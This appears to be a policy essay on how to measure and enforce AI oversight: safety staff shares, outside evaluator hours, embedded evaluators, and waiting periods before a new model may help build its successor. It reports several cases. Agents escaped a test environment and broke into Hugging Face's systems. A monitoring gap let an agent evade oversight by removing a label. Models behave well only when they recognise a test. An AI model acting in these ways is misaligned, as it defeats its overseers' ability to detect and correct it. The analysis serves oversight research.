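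Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes another team, which stress-tests AI systems to learn the full extent of their abilities and provides evidence about cybersecurity and national security. The team's recent work includes a service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software. This is useful to the public, and knowing what a model can do is part of overseeing it. But someone who spends the month finding flaws in other people's software isn't checking Anthropic's own agents. One company might therefore count the whole team as safety staff while a competitor counts only half of a similar one.

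The reported share probably depends most on whether security and product safeguards count as safety work. Every big technology company employs people to keep out hackers and deal with abusive customers. If these jobs count, a company could report a high safety share without having anyone who studies whether its models might deceive their overseers. But excluding them would omit work that oversight depends on, since a developer can't oversee a stolen model. Separate figures for each kind of work would be more informative than one total.

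Two people with the same title can also differ greatly in skill and authority. A senior researcher who knows how a model was trained may spot problems that three new recruits would miss. Authority can matter even more, because a reviewer who can stop a release has a power that advisers lack, however many there are. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for instance, lacked the authority to secure its own compute.

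### Work done by agents

AI agents now do much of the work that staff used to do, and headcounts leave them out. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organisation. 华尔街见闻 points out that the six-to-one figure omits agents that run entirely on their own. The full ratio is therefore higher.

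An hour of agent time isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time, and there is no accepted way to convert between them. This makes transfers of staff hard to interpret. A researcher who moves from pretraining to alignment may direct a large group of agents there, and so add far more than one person's work. The remaining pretraining staff may also make up for the loss by using more agents.

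Agents can raise the safety share even when safety gains nothing. 华尔街见闻 reported that, in an internal survey in April, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Suppose the example lab increases its safety staff from 100 to 120 but uses agents instead of new hires everywhere else. Its total staff rises to 1,020 and its safety share from 10% to almost 12%, although there is just as much agent output to check as before.

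A safety headcount can also miss people who do oversight in other jobs. Wilmers and colleagues describe "meta-work", in which employees build tools to see what their agents are doing and monitor the results. Its share rose from 10% to 22%, according to the Korean summary. If the example lab's 1,080 other employees spent 22% of their time on meta-work, that would equal about 238 full-time jobs, twice the safety staff. Only part of that time should count as oversight, because some of it goes to making agents more productive.

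Counting people is still useful because the number of people available limits how much work they can oversee, if oversight means that a person understands what happened. Wilmers and colleagues identify human attention as the bottleneck for agents' output. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

### A third of the example lab's staff

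The example lab's agents now produce ten times as much as a year earlier. Suppose the lab meets a much stricter floor by raising its safety staff from 120 to 400, a third of all staff. The last column of the table assumes that each safety worker still checks as much as at the start of the year, when 100 of them covered half of the agents' output.

| Example lab (invented figures) | Share of staff | Agent output per safety worker | Output checked |
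|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year, 100 safety staff | 10% | 1.0 | 50% |
| End of year, 120 safety staff | 10% | 8.3 | 6% |
| End of year, 400 safety staff | 33% | 2.5 | 20% |
| End of year, 1,000 safety staff | 83% | 1.0 | 50% |

With a third of its staff on safety, the lab still has 2.5 times as much agent output per safety worker as it did a year before. To return to the original ratio, it would need 1,000 safety workers, which would leave 200 people for everything else.

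Moving 280 people into safety would probably reduce agent output somewhat, because they had been directing agents. If output fell in proportion to the number of staff outside safety, it would drop by about a quarter, and output per safety worker would be 1.9 times the original level. Better tools could help more. If they tripled the amount each person could check, with no loss of quality, 400 safety workers would cover 60% of the output, which is more than the lab managed at the start. The extra staff would still make a large difference, since 120 workers with the same tools would cover only 18%.

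The lab can raise its safety share from 10% to a third only once. This gains a factor of 3.3, but at a constant share the lab's output per safety worker grows 8.3-fold a year, which cancels the gain in under seven months. Even if every employee worked on safety, the tenfold gain would last only about 13 months. In terms of the rule O ≥ f(C), the work to be overseen can keep growing after the staff share reaches its maximum of 100%.

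A rule could instead limit how much agent output a lab may produce per safety worker. The number of safety workers required would then grow with the amount of work they have to check, and a lab that couldn't hire fast enough would have to run fewer agents. The rule would need a measure of output that a lab couldn't lower by, for example, bundling ten code changes into one, which is harder to define than a count of staff.

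### Staff shares as a signal

Amodei proposes five principles for legislation, none of which sets a minimum for safety staff or spending. Staff shares may be more useful as evidence of a company's priorities. Skilled researchers are scarce, and a company that takes them off its next model gives up the work they would have done on it. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the user RogerDearnaley counted the transfer of researchers among several "costly actions" that made Anthropic's announcement more than a delay.

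A staff transfer is also harder to fake than a budget line, because hundreds of colleagues know whether the 100 employees really changed jobs, and any of them could contradict the company in public. Another commenter on the post made a similar point about the pretraining delay, expecting someone to blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead.

Publishing the share could also influence competitors. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few recruits do so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If researchers prefer to work where safety gets a fifth of the staff, other companies have a reason to match that share. This only works if the figures are comparable, so the companies would first have to agree on what counts as safety work.

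It is hard to judge from outside how much Anthropic gave up by lending the 100 people to safety work. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and $120 million a year in staff costs is about 0.15% of that. The greater loss is the research that the 100 people would otherwise have done. But Anthropic had put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, and some pretraining staff presumably had less to do in the meantime, so lending them out then would have displaced less research than usual. The move would be stronger evidence of Anthropic's priorities if most of the 100 were still working on safety several months after pretraining resumed, and if the company hadn't filled their old jobs.

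## Evaluator hours and access for each model

A company's safety staff check models that their employer wants to sell. Outside evaluators have less of a conflict of interest, so a rule could require a minimum number of evaluator hours, the time that people from outside the company spend testing a new model or inspecting how the company built it. The example lab gives outside evaluators 2,000 hours with each of its four models a year.

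Evaluator hours are an input measure. They are fairly easy to verify, because evaluators can keep timesheets and the company has its own login records. But how much an evaluator can learn in an hour depends heavily on what the company lets them see.

### The time evaluators have had

Outside evaluators had a week or less with two of Anthropic's 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The evaluators for Sonnet 4.5 included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

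In 2026, some evaluators began working inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases. METR conducted one alone and the other with the research organisation Redwood Research, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices for a longer stay (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

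| Date | Evaluators and company | Time and people | What they could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Several groups, Anthropic | A week or less per model | The model before release |
| March 2026 | METR, Anthropic | One person for three weeks | Part of the system that monitors internal agents |
| July–August 2026 | METR and Redwood, OpenAI | Six days on site | Agents' behaviour in the incident, but without being able to query the model involved |
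| From October 2026 | METR, Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools, with company equipment |

METR's one person at Anthropic had about 120 hours, assuming three 40-hour weeks. If all six people on the current team work there full time, at roughly 1,800 hours a year each, they will have about 10,800 hours a year, more than the 8,000 hours the example lab gives evaluators for all its models combined.

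The visit to OpenAI shows how hard it is to set evaluator hours in advance. The evaluators planned to stay two days but needed two more visits to clarify questions and address weaknesses in drafts of their report. There was still so much material that they had to hand a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

### Rules that already set a number

The European Union comes closest to setting a minimum evaluation time. Under its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. That is at least four times as long as the evaluators of the two Claude models had. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement by its drafters published by the Future of Life Institute. Companies that sign it must arrange independent evaluations. The drafters discussed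 dropping that requirement but kept it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025).

The length of access doesn't determine how many hours evaluators work, though. One evaluator working for 20 business days supplies 160 hours, so the example lab's 2,000 hours would require 12 to 13 people. A company could therefore give a very small team the full 20 days and still get a shallow evaluation. Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the number of evaluators stays the same, so that longer access means more expert hours. A rule would have to specify both the length of access and the number of evaluator hours.

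Under an executive order, the US government asks developers of certain frontier models for up to 30 days of access before release, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). That is about 21 working days, almost the same as the EU's 20. But the EU's 20 days are a minimum, whereas a company could satisfy the US request with a few days because 30 is the maximum. The US access also goes to the government, whereas the EU's 20 days apply to the people evaluating the model.

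The Illinois law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, whether or not they release a model. An annual audit is easy to enforce, but the example lab would train four new models between audits.

### What counts as a training run

A floor could apply to each training run instead of each released model, which would also cover models that a company keeps for its own use. The simplest definition is:

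**evaluator hours for a run = the sum of the hours each outside evaluator spends on models from that run**

"Run" is hard to define. A company may pretrain a model, put it through several rounds of reinforcement learning and keep adjusting it after release. It may also build several products on one pretrained model. At 2,000 hours per run, the example lab's obligation depends on what it counts as a run.

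| How the example lab counts its year | Runs | Evaluator hours required |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four models is one run | 4 | 8,000 |
| Pretraining and later training are separate runs | 8 | 16,000 |
| All four models share a pretrained base and count as one run | 1 | 2,000 |

The models and the work are the same in every row, so the lab has a reason to merge its runs. If it trains continuously, it can say that it has only one run, which never ends, and any hours due at the end of a run are then never due. A lab can also benefit from splitting a run if the rule covers only runs above a certain size, because several small runs may all avoid the rule.

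A lab can also count the same hours more than once. If evaluators spend 1,000 hours on the pretrained base that all four models share, and the lab credits that work to each model, it reports 4,000 hours. Some credit is reasonable because evaluators learn about the later models by studying the base, but they learn nothing about what later training changed. Similarly, the EU's Code lets a company skip outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. This saves effort on minor updates, but a long series of them could add up to a very different model.

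One way to avoid drawing these lines is to require hours in proportion to total training compute, which stays the same however a lab divides its runs. The example lab's compute triples over the year, so its requirement would rise from 8,000 hours to 24,000. Another way is to require a fixed number of hours per quarter and add more whenever something important changes. Charnock and colleagues list possible triggers in *Embedded Assessments*, including a large capability gain, access to new tools, changes to monitoring and serious incidents. Evaluators often can't see these changes from outside, so they would depend on the company to report them.

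### Ten times the material

Suppose the example lab's evaluators spend all 2,000 hours reading records of what its agents did. At six minutes a record, they read 20,000 records. If the agents produce a million records per model at the start of the year, the evaluators read 2% of them. By the end of the year, the agents produce ten million per model, and the evaluators read 0.2%.

How much this matters depends on what the evaluators are looking for. If one record in 10,000 shows the same bad habit, a random sample of 20,000 has about an 86% chance of including at least one example, whether there are a million records or ten million. Evaluators with a fixed number of hours are therefore about as likely to find common problems when the number of records grows. But if only five records show an agent sabotaging the lab's research, the chance of reading at least one of them falls from about 10%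 with a million records to 1% with ten million. A fixed number of hours is least effective for finding a few deliberate acts, which could do the most damage.

Some tests don't take longer when agents do more work. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes about as long at a lab running a thousand agents as at one running a million. It would make sense to set separate minimums for testing a model's abilities and for reviewing its conduct, and to raise only the minimum for review as agents do more work.

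To get back to reading 2% of the records, the example lab would need 80,000 evaluator hours a year, or about 44 full-time people instead of four or five. After another year of the same growth, it would need around 440. McAleese's 2025 estimate put the whole field of technical AI safety at roughly 600 people. There are therefore too few people to keep meeting a floor on evaluator hours, just as there are for a floor on safety staff. Evaluators will need AI tools to choose which records to read, and someone will have to check those tools.

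### What evaluators can see

*Expanding External Access* distinguishes three depths of access to a model. Black-box access lets evaluators question the model and read its answers, sometimes with its chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and lets evaluators train it further on their own data. White-box access lets them examine and change its internal activity. Charnock and colleagues combine these with different amounts of information about training data, safeguards and the company's own tests. They suggest that the lowest level might be enough for a minor update and that a large jump in capability calls for more. But deeper access makes it easier for evaluators to leak trade secrets or work out how a model was built.

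Extra hours can't always make up for shallow access, as METR's pilot at Anthropic illustrates. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, host Rob Wiblin explains that METR's evaluator had to imagine being "an evil Claude" and work out how to start a rogue deployment, in which a model runs on the inside but outside the company's control. METR found that part of the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could remove the label by changing one setting and avoid the monitoring altogether. Someone who could only put questions to Claude might have spent 2,000 hours without finding this flaw, because it was in Anthropic's systems and not in the model.

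When evaluators get access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a new model internally for a long time before releasing it, and during that time a misaligned model could interfere with the training of its successor. The EU's 20 days and the American 30 days could both begin after the most dangerous period.

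METR has also worked with several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine non-public evidence about how well the companies control their agents, according to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* on the site backlist. This was broader than a pre-release test, and the results were easier to compare than those of four separate reviews with different terms would have been.

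### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's essays propose giving embedded evaluators ongoing access to AI companies rather than a set number of hours. In the first essay, the evaluators' job is to verify that a company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how models are trained and how they turn out. In the second, he proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that all frontier companies would have to open their safety practices and risk controls to these evaluators.

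Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators get the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The company would have to give a reason whenever it refused a request. Evaluators would work at the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. An outsider could check several of these terms, for example by tracking how many requests the company refused, how long it took to grant the others and whether the reports came out on time.

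Other industries have similar arrangements. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. American slaughterhouses face a stricter rule and may not slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is there, so work stops when the inspector leaves. A comparable rule for AI, which no current arrangement with evaluators includes, would require a company to stop using its agents for capabilities research whenever the evaluators lost their access.

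Companies can also use the word "embedded" loosely. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and thinks the investigations are valuable, but concludes that they fall short of what Altman promised. A count of OpenAI's embedded evaluators would still include all four assessors.

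Giving evaluators access doesn't automatically inform the public. Under METR's terms with Anthropic, the company may remove any non-public information from a report, but METR may disclose that the company did so and whether the findings depend on the missing information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Such disclosures show readers how much they are taking on trust, but readers still can't check the conclusion themselves, and the terms work only if readers trust METR.

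Apollo would organise the work around a company's safety claims instead of hours. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it lists four that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
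- Monitors would detect reasoning about it.

Evaluators need different access to check each claim. They need to see the training environments for the first, for instance, and records of the model's real work for the third. Recording which claims evaluators can confirm comes closer to measuring outcomes than counting hours does, because they could spend thousands of hours at a company and still be unable to confirm any of the four.

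### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators learn less from an hour of testing if the model behaves well only because it has noticed the test. This is already a practical problem. Research cited by Charnock and colleagues found that during one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Apollo raised a similar concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low deception rate might have reflected awareness of being tested rather than honesty.

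Suppose the example lab's next model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Evaluators would then learn about its normal behaviour from only 200 of the 2,000 hours, and they wouldn't know which 200. Doubling the hours would add 200 more useful hours and 1,800 more that make the model look safer than it is.

Embedded evaluators have some ways around this. They can study records of the model's real work, where there is no test for it to notice. AI graders can go through a large number of these records while the evaluators read a smaller sample themselves. Evaluators can also examine versions saved during training, because a model may talk openly about its aims at one stage and stop later. With white-box access, they can look for signs of dishonesty in the model's internal activity. These methods aren't certain to work either. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect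 severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model nicknamed Hacker-Opus, even though it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

### Skill, independence and supply

Counting evaluator hours doesn't measure the evaluators' expertise. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Evaluators may need as much expertise as a senior alignment researcher to judge whether today's alignment methods will work on the next generation of models. AI companies also want to hire people with that expertise, and can pay them very well.

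Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that, to be independent, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the critic SE Gyges doubts that METR is independent enough, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

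Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The second problem seems more serious, because a company could still withdraw access after a bad report even if METR could afford more staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Legislation of the kind Amodei proposes could fix part of this by making access compulsory and letting the government block a model.

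Money for evaluation is growing quickly. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. This investment could help with the shortage, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. A company that pays for its evaluators' training and equipment may find it hard to show that those evaluators are independent.

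If the minimum number of evaluator hours were set too high for the supply of qualified people, companies would be tempted to fill the hours with less experienced ones. The EU's Code instead exempts a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. This avoids blocking a model because of a shortage the company didn't cause, but more models can go without outside evaluation as evaluators become scarcer.

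## Waiting periods before a new model helps build the next

Outside evaluators get only as much time with a new model as the company allows. A waiting period would guarantee them some time. For a fixed number of days after training a model, the company could not use it to help build its successors. The rule uses calendar time as a proxy for oversight, in the hope that people will spend those days finding out what is wrong with the model before it helps build the next one.

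### The law and the trial

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed a waiting period for the whole industry and announced that Anthropic would try a shorter one. The mathematician Häggström (2026) quotes both passages in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI models write code that filters training data or make a chip's calculations more efficient, as they have for years. At the other end, which he calls "full RSI", each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. He uses the waiting period to draw a line between the two ends.

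| | Proposed law | Anthropic's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days |
| Who can lengthen it | A qualified agency | Anthropic |
| Models | Frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" | Each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" |
| Forbidden use | Enhancing the capabilities of future frontier models | Research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models |

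The announcement came weeks after Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic's safety and security teams can use a new model from the first day. This exemption is sensible, because Anthropic's own models did much of the work of finding the 18,000 security issues that the company recently fixed. But it also requires the company to decide which work counts as safety, the same problem that makes compute shares hard to audit.

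The proposed law seems to forbid more than the trial does. A new model can improve its successors without doing research, for instance by writing text that the company trains them on. The law's wording would cover that, but the trial may not, depending on what Anthropic means by research.

Neither wording stops a company from selling the new model immediately, and a customer could use it to do AI research. elifland and romeo therefore distinguish waits that apply only inside the company from "uniform" waits that also apply to outside users. Under an internal-only wait, a competitor could use Anthropic's newest model for AI research while Anthropic's own researchers waited for it. That is unlikely for now, because Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse.

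In August, before the essay appeared, Lifland and colleagues suggested a rule that only models at least nine months old may assist with AI research. The AI Futures Project now calls this a deployment lag. Under elifland and romeo's definition, an X-month lag lets a company use models it trained at least X months ago, or newer ones that are no more capable than those. They contrast this with a freeze, which bars models above a set capability level from doing AI research. The models that do the research keep improving under a lag but stop at the set level under a freeze.

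### What the example lab loses

During the waiting period, a lab's researchers and agents keep working with the previous model, so the lab loses only the extra work the new model could have done in that time.

The example lab trains four models a year, or one every 91 days. Suppose each model makes capabilities research 20% faster than the one before, and the research for the next model takes 91 days if the lab can use its newest model from the start. With a 14-day wait, the lab spends the first 14 days working with the old model and gets as much done as it would have in 11.7 days with the new one. The next model is therefore 2.3 days late. A 60-day wait makes it 10 days late, and a 90-day wait makes it 15 days late.

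The table shows how late the lab is after four models, for different improvements from one model to the next.

| Research speed-up from each new model (invented figures) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 days | 22 days | 33 days |
| 20% | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |
| 50% | 19 days | 80 days | 120 days |
| 100% | 28 days | 120 days | 180 days |

If models improve slowly, the wait slows the lab very little, because the old model is nearly as good as the new one. The lab can also make up some of the lost speed by running more copies of the old model, since the rule doesn't limit their number.

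The wait has a larger effect when models arrive more often. If the example lab trained a new model every two weeks, a 14-day wait would always keep its research one model behind, and a 60-day wait would keep it four or five models behind. This is a good argument for the rule, because the wait would slow companies only a little at today's pace but much more if AI research started to accelerate out of control. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which operators lower into a nuclear reactor to slow the reaction.

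### Two estimates from one model

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long the wait would postpone superintelligence, using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress could speed up. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's own estimates for two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

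| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The results differ mainly because the milestones do. A company loses a little time with each new model, so the losses add up and a late milestone slips further than an early one. The delay can even exceed the wait itself. For short waits, the reasoning used for the example lab leads to a rough formula:

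**delay ≈ wait × ln(AI speed-up at the milestone ÷ AI speed-up at the start)**

The AI speed-up is how many times faster research goes because of AI, and ln is the natural logarithm. The delay is about as long as the wait if the speed-up grows by a factor of 2.7 before the milestone, and about twice as long as the wait if it grows by a factor of 7.4.

Applying the formula in reverse to Lifland's results for a 14-day wait gives a 2.7-fold increase by the time AI research is fully automated and a 7.4-fold increase by the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock's 37 days give about a 14-fold increase by superintelligence. These factors are only rough, because the AI Futures Project's model is much more complicated than this formula. But they rise in the expected order, which suggests that the two sets of estimates are compatible.

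A 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 2.6 days per day of waiting, but a 60-day wait postpones it by only 2.1. A likely reason is that a longer wait slows research more, so the newest model is less far ahead of the one the company has to use.

The estimates share a model and its assumptions, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. As ronbodkin's analysis showed, the model fixes the growth of compute in advance and lets AI systems acquire research taste quickly. It also relies on current estimates of how much AI already helps. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, removed the part not due to AI, and calculated that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. But METR would not be surprised if the overall speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland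 describes his delays as medians of wide distributions, and Gould and Bostock's "126 days" shouldn't be read as any more precise.

Lifland also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement to a model, and he calls both assumptions generous. Congress would have to move extraordinarily fast to pass a law by January, and Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models. Every forecaster in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* expects AI to reach the first milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. That milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. If the forecasters are right, a law that took effect late in 2027 could miss most of the period it was written for.

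A slower takeoff would give lawmakers more time, but a 60-day wait would postpone milestones due in 2029 by roughly as many days as it would in a faster takeoff. In the formula, the delay depends on the total growth in the AI speed-up, regardless of how long that growth takes. With slower growth, the old model would be closer to the new one at any moment, but the company would go through more waits.

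In his September essay, Amodei argued that an extra "year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't delay AI that long. At 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting, a one-year delay would require a wait of at least 174 days, and probably longer because each added day of waiting produces less delay. The nine-month lag suggested in August could produce a one-year delay, but the 60 to 90 days in the proposed law could do so only if the agency used its power to lengthen the wait.

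### When the clock starts

A waiting period has a major advantage over the measures in the previous sections because it is easy to calculate. Two outsiders who know when a company finished training a model and when it first used the model for research will agree on how long it waited, although finding out those dates is harder.

Training doesn't always have a clear end, so a company could declare a model finished, start the waiting period and keep improving the model during it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that before using a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, the company file its hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so even a small change to the model produces a different fingerprint. The auditor can use the hash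 to confirm which checkpoint the company filed, and when, without seeing the model.

The waiting period runs separately for each checkpoint. The example lab could file a checkpoint every day, and after the first wait, a new one would become usable every day. Its research would then always use a checkpoint one waiting period older than the newest, which is close to what Lifland assumes in his estimate.

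The company may continue training the model during the wait. annawang considered blocking this training too, but thinks companies would respond by submitting fewer checkpoints for testing. A block would also create a software overhang.

The other date is when the company first uses the model for research. A company could hide that use on unmonitored chips, so Lifland argues this rule needs verified reports of compute too. An auditor could then search Dean and Larsen's proposed logs for AI research jobs that a model launched during its waiting period. Embedded evaluators could ask staff which model they were using.

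### Small updates

Amodei's proposed law would need a definition of "significantly greater capabilities". Without one, a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

Suppose the law covers any model that speeds up research by at least 10% more than the previous one. The example lab switches from quarterly releases that each bring a 20% improvement to updates every two weeks that each bring 3%. No update reaches 10%, so the lab never has to wait. After six updates, or 12 weeks, its model is 19% better.

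Comparing each update with the last model that completed a wait closes this loophole. The lab's first three updates add up to 9%, but the fourth brings the total to 13% and triggers the wait. annawang recommends this comparison and would apply it to every checkpoint in a model family. A developer who wrongly claimed that a model fell outside the rule would face a penalty, and models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt however much they improved.

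Applying this rule requires a way to measure the 10%. General benchmarks may miss a model that is only slightly better at most tasks but much better at designing experiments, the ability this rule is about. The speed-up in research is a more relevant measure, but a company can't observe it directly until researchers have used the model, which the rule forbids. Evaluators could instead give the old and new models the same set of past research problems and compare the results. The company would have an incentive to make the new model look weak, so it shouldn't run that comparison alone.

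The alternative is for the waiting period to cover every change, as in Lifland's estimate. Nobody would have to decide which changes are significant, but a company would have to wait before using a model with even a minor bug fix. For urgent fixes, annawang's scheme allows an auditor to release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific emergency, such as a model that is already causing damage. A public body later confirms or revokes the decision.

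### Time that nobody has to use

Amodei argues that the wait keeps people in the loop. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), he concedes that 14 days is a limited delay but argues that it is enough to prevent a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. That is true, but the rule doesn't require a person to do anything during the wait. A model could build its successor, the company could leave the successor untouched for 60 days, and the successor could then build the next model. This would still be full RSI, limited to about six models a year, or 26 with a 14-day wait, and people might not understand any of them.

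In the rule O ≥ f(C), the wait delays the growth of C, but whether O grows depends on how the company uses the time. If the example lab's safety staff spend all 60 days reviewing the old model's work, they will know no more about the new model at the end than at the start.

A longer wait gives evaluators more time and makes better use of a small supply of experts. Fourteen calendar days contain 10 working days, half of what the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Sixty days contain about 43. Completing the example lab's 2,000 evaluator hours would take 25 people working full time during a 14-day wait, but only six during a 60-day wait.

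Some problems appear only when a model does real work, and a model in its waiting period isn't yet doing the work that worries people most. Anthropic's exemption helps a little, because evaluators can study what the new model does for the safety and security teams. annawang's version permits only safety testing, which gives a dangerous model fewer chances to do harm but leaves evaluators with fewer records of ordinary behaviour.

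annawang ties the wait more closely to oversight in two ways. The company has to spend the period testing the model, and the period grows, from 10 days at first to possibly 90. The reason for the increase is that more capable models have problems that take longer to find, such as those that arise in large groups of agents, in long tasks or when a model remembers earlier work. This gives f an upward slope, measured in days.

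A regulator could set that slope by recording when testers find problems. Suppose the example lab's testers find 12 serious problems in the first week, five in the second and none in the next three. Two weeks was probably long enough for that model and those tests. If the testers are still finding five problems a week when the wait ends, it was too short. Companies would have to report the problems honestly. A team that barely tested the model would also find nothing and seem to need no wait, so outside evaluators should do at least part of the testing.

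Another option is to replace the fixed number of days with a condition. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, favours blocking the internal use of new models over moving compute away from capabilities research. elifland and romeo note that he mostly discusses this as part of a system based on risk assessments, in which the company would wait until the risk was acceptable, whether that took a week or a year. This is closer to what people want from a pacing rule, but it loses the main advantage of a fixed wait, which is that outsiders can agree on a date much more easily than on a level of risk.

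### Is 14 days too short?

Häggström finds the 14-day trial so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. In September he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he understood Amodei to be suggesting a slowdown to 50. Häggström himself wants the car to stop, and after seeing the 14-day trial he thinks 85 would have been a fairer description of Amodei's suggestion.

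Häggström supports this with a simple calculation. If Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control of its AI, and makes no progress during each 14-day wait, the trial gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. He regards six generations as optimistic, and the assumption of no progress is even more generous, because research continues during the wait. In the example lab, where each model speeds up research by 20%, six waits would gain only 14 days, so his objection is stronger than his figures suggest.

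Amodei calls the trial of a 14-day wait a "first small step" and says that Anthropic may lengthen it. Lifland wants waits longer than 90 days, but considers the effect of 14-day waits "non-negligible" if Anthropic keeps to them throughout the takeoff. He also sees value in practising the technique. He estimates that the 14-day waits would delay dangerous capabilities more than the six-week postponement of pretraining would.

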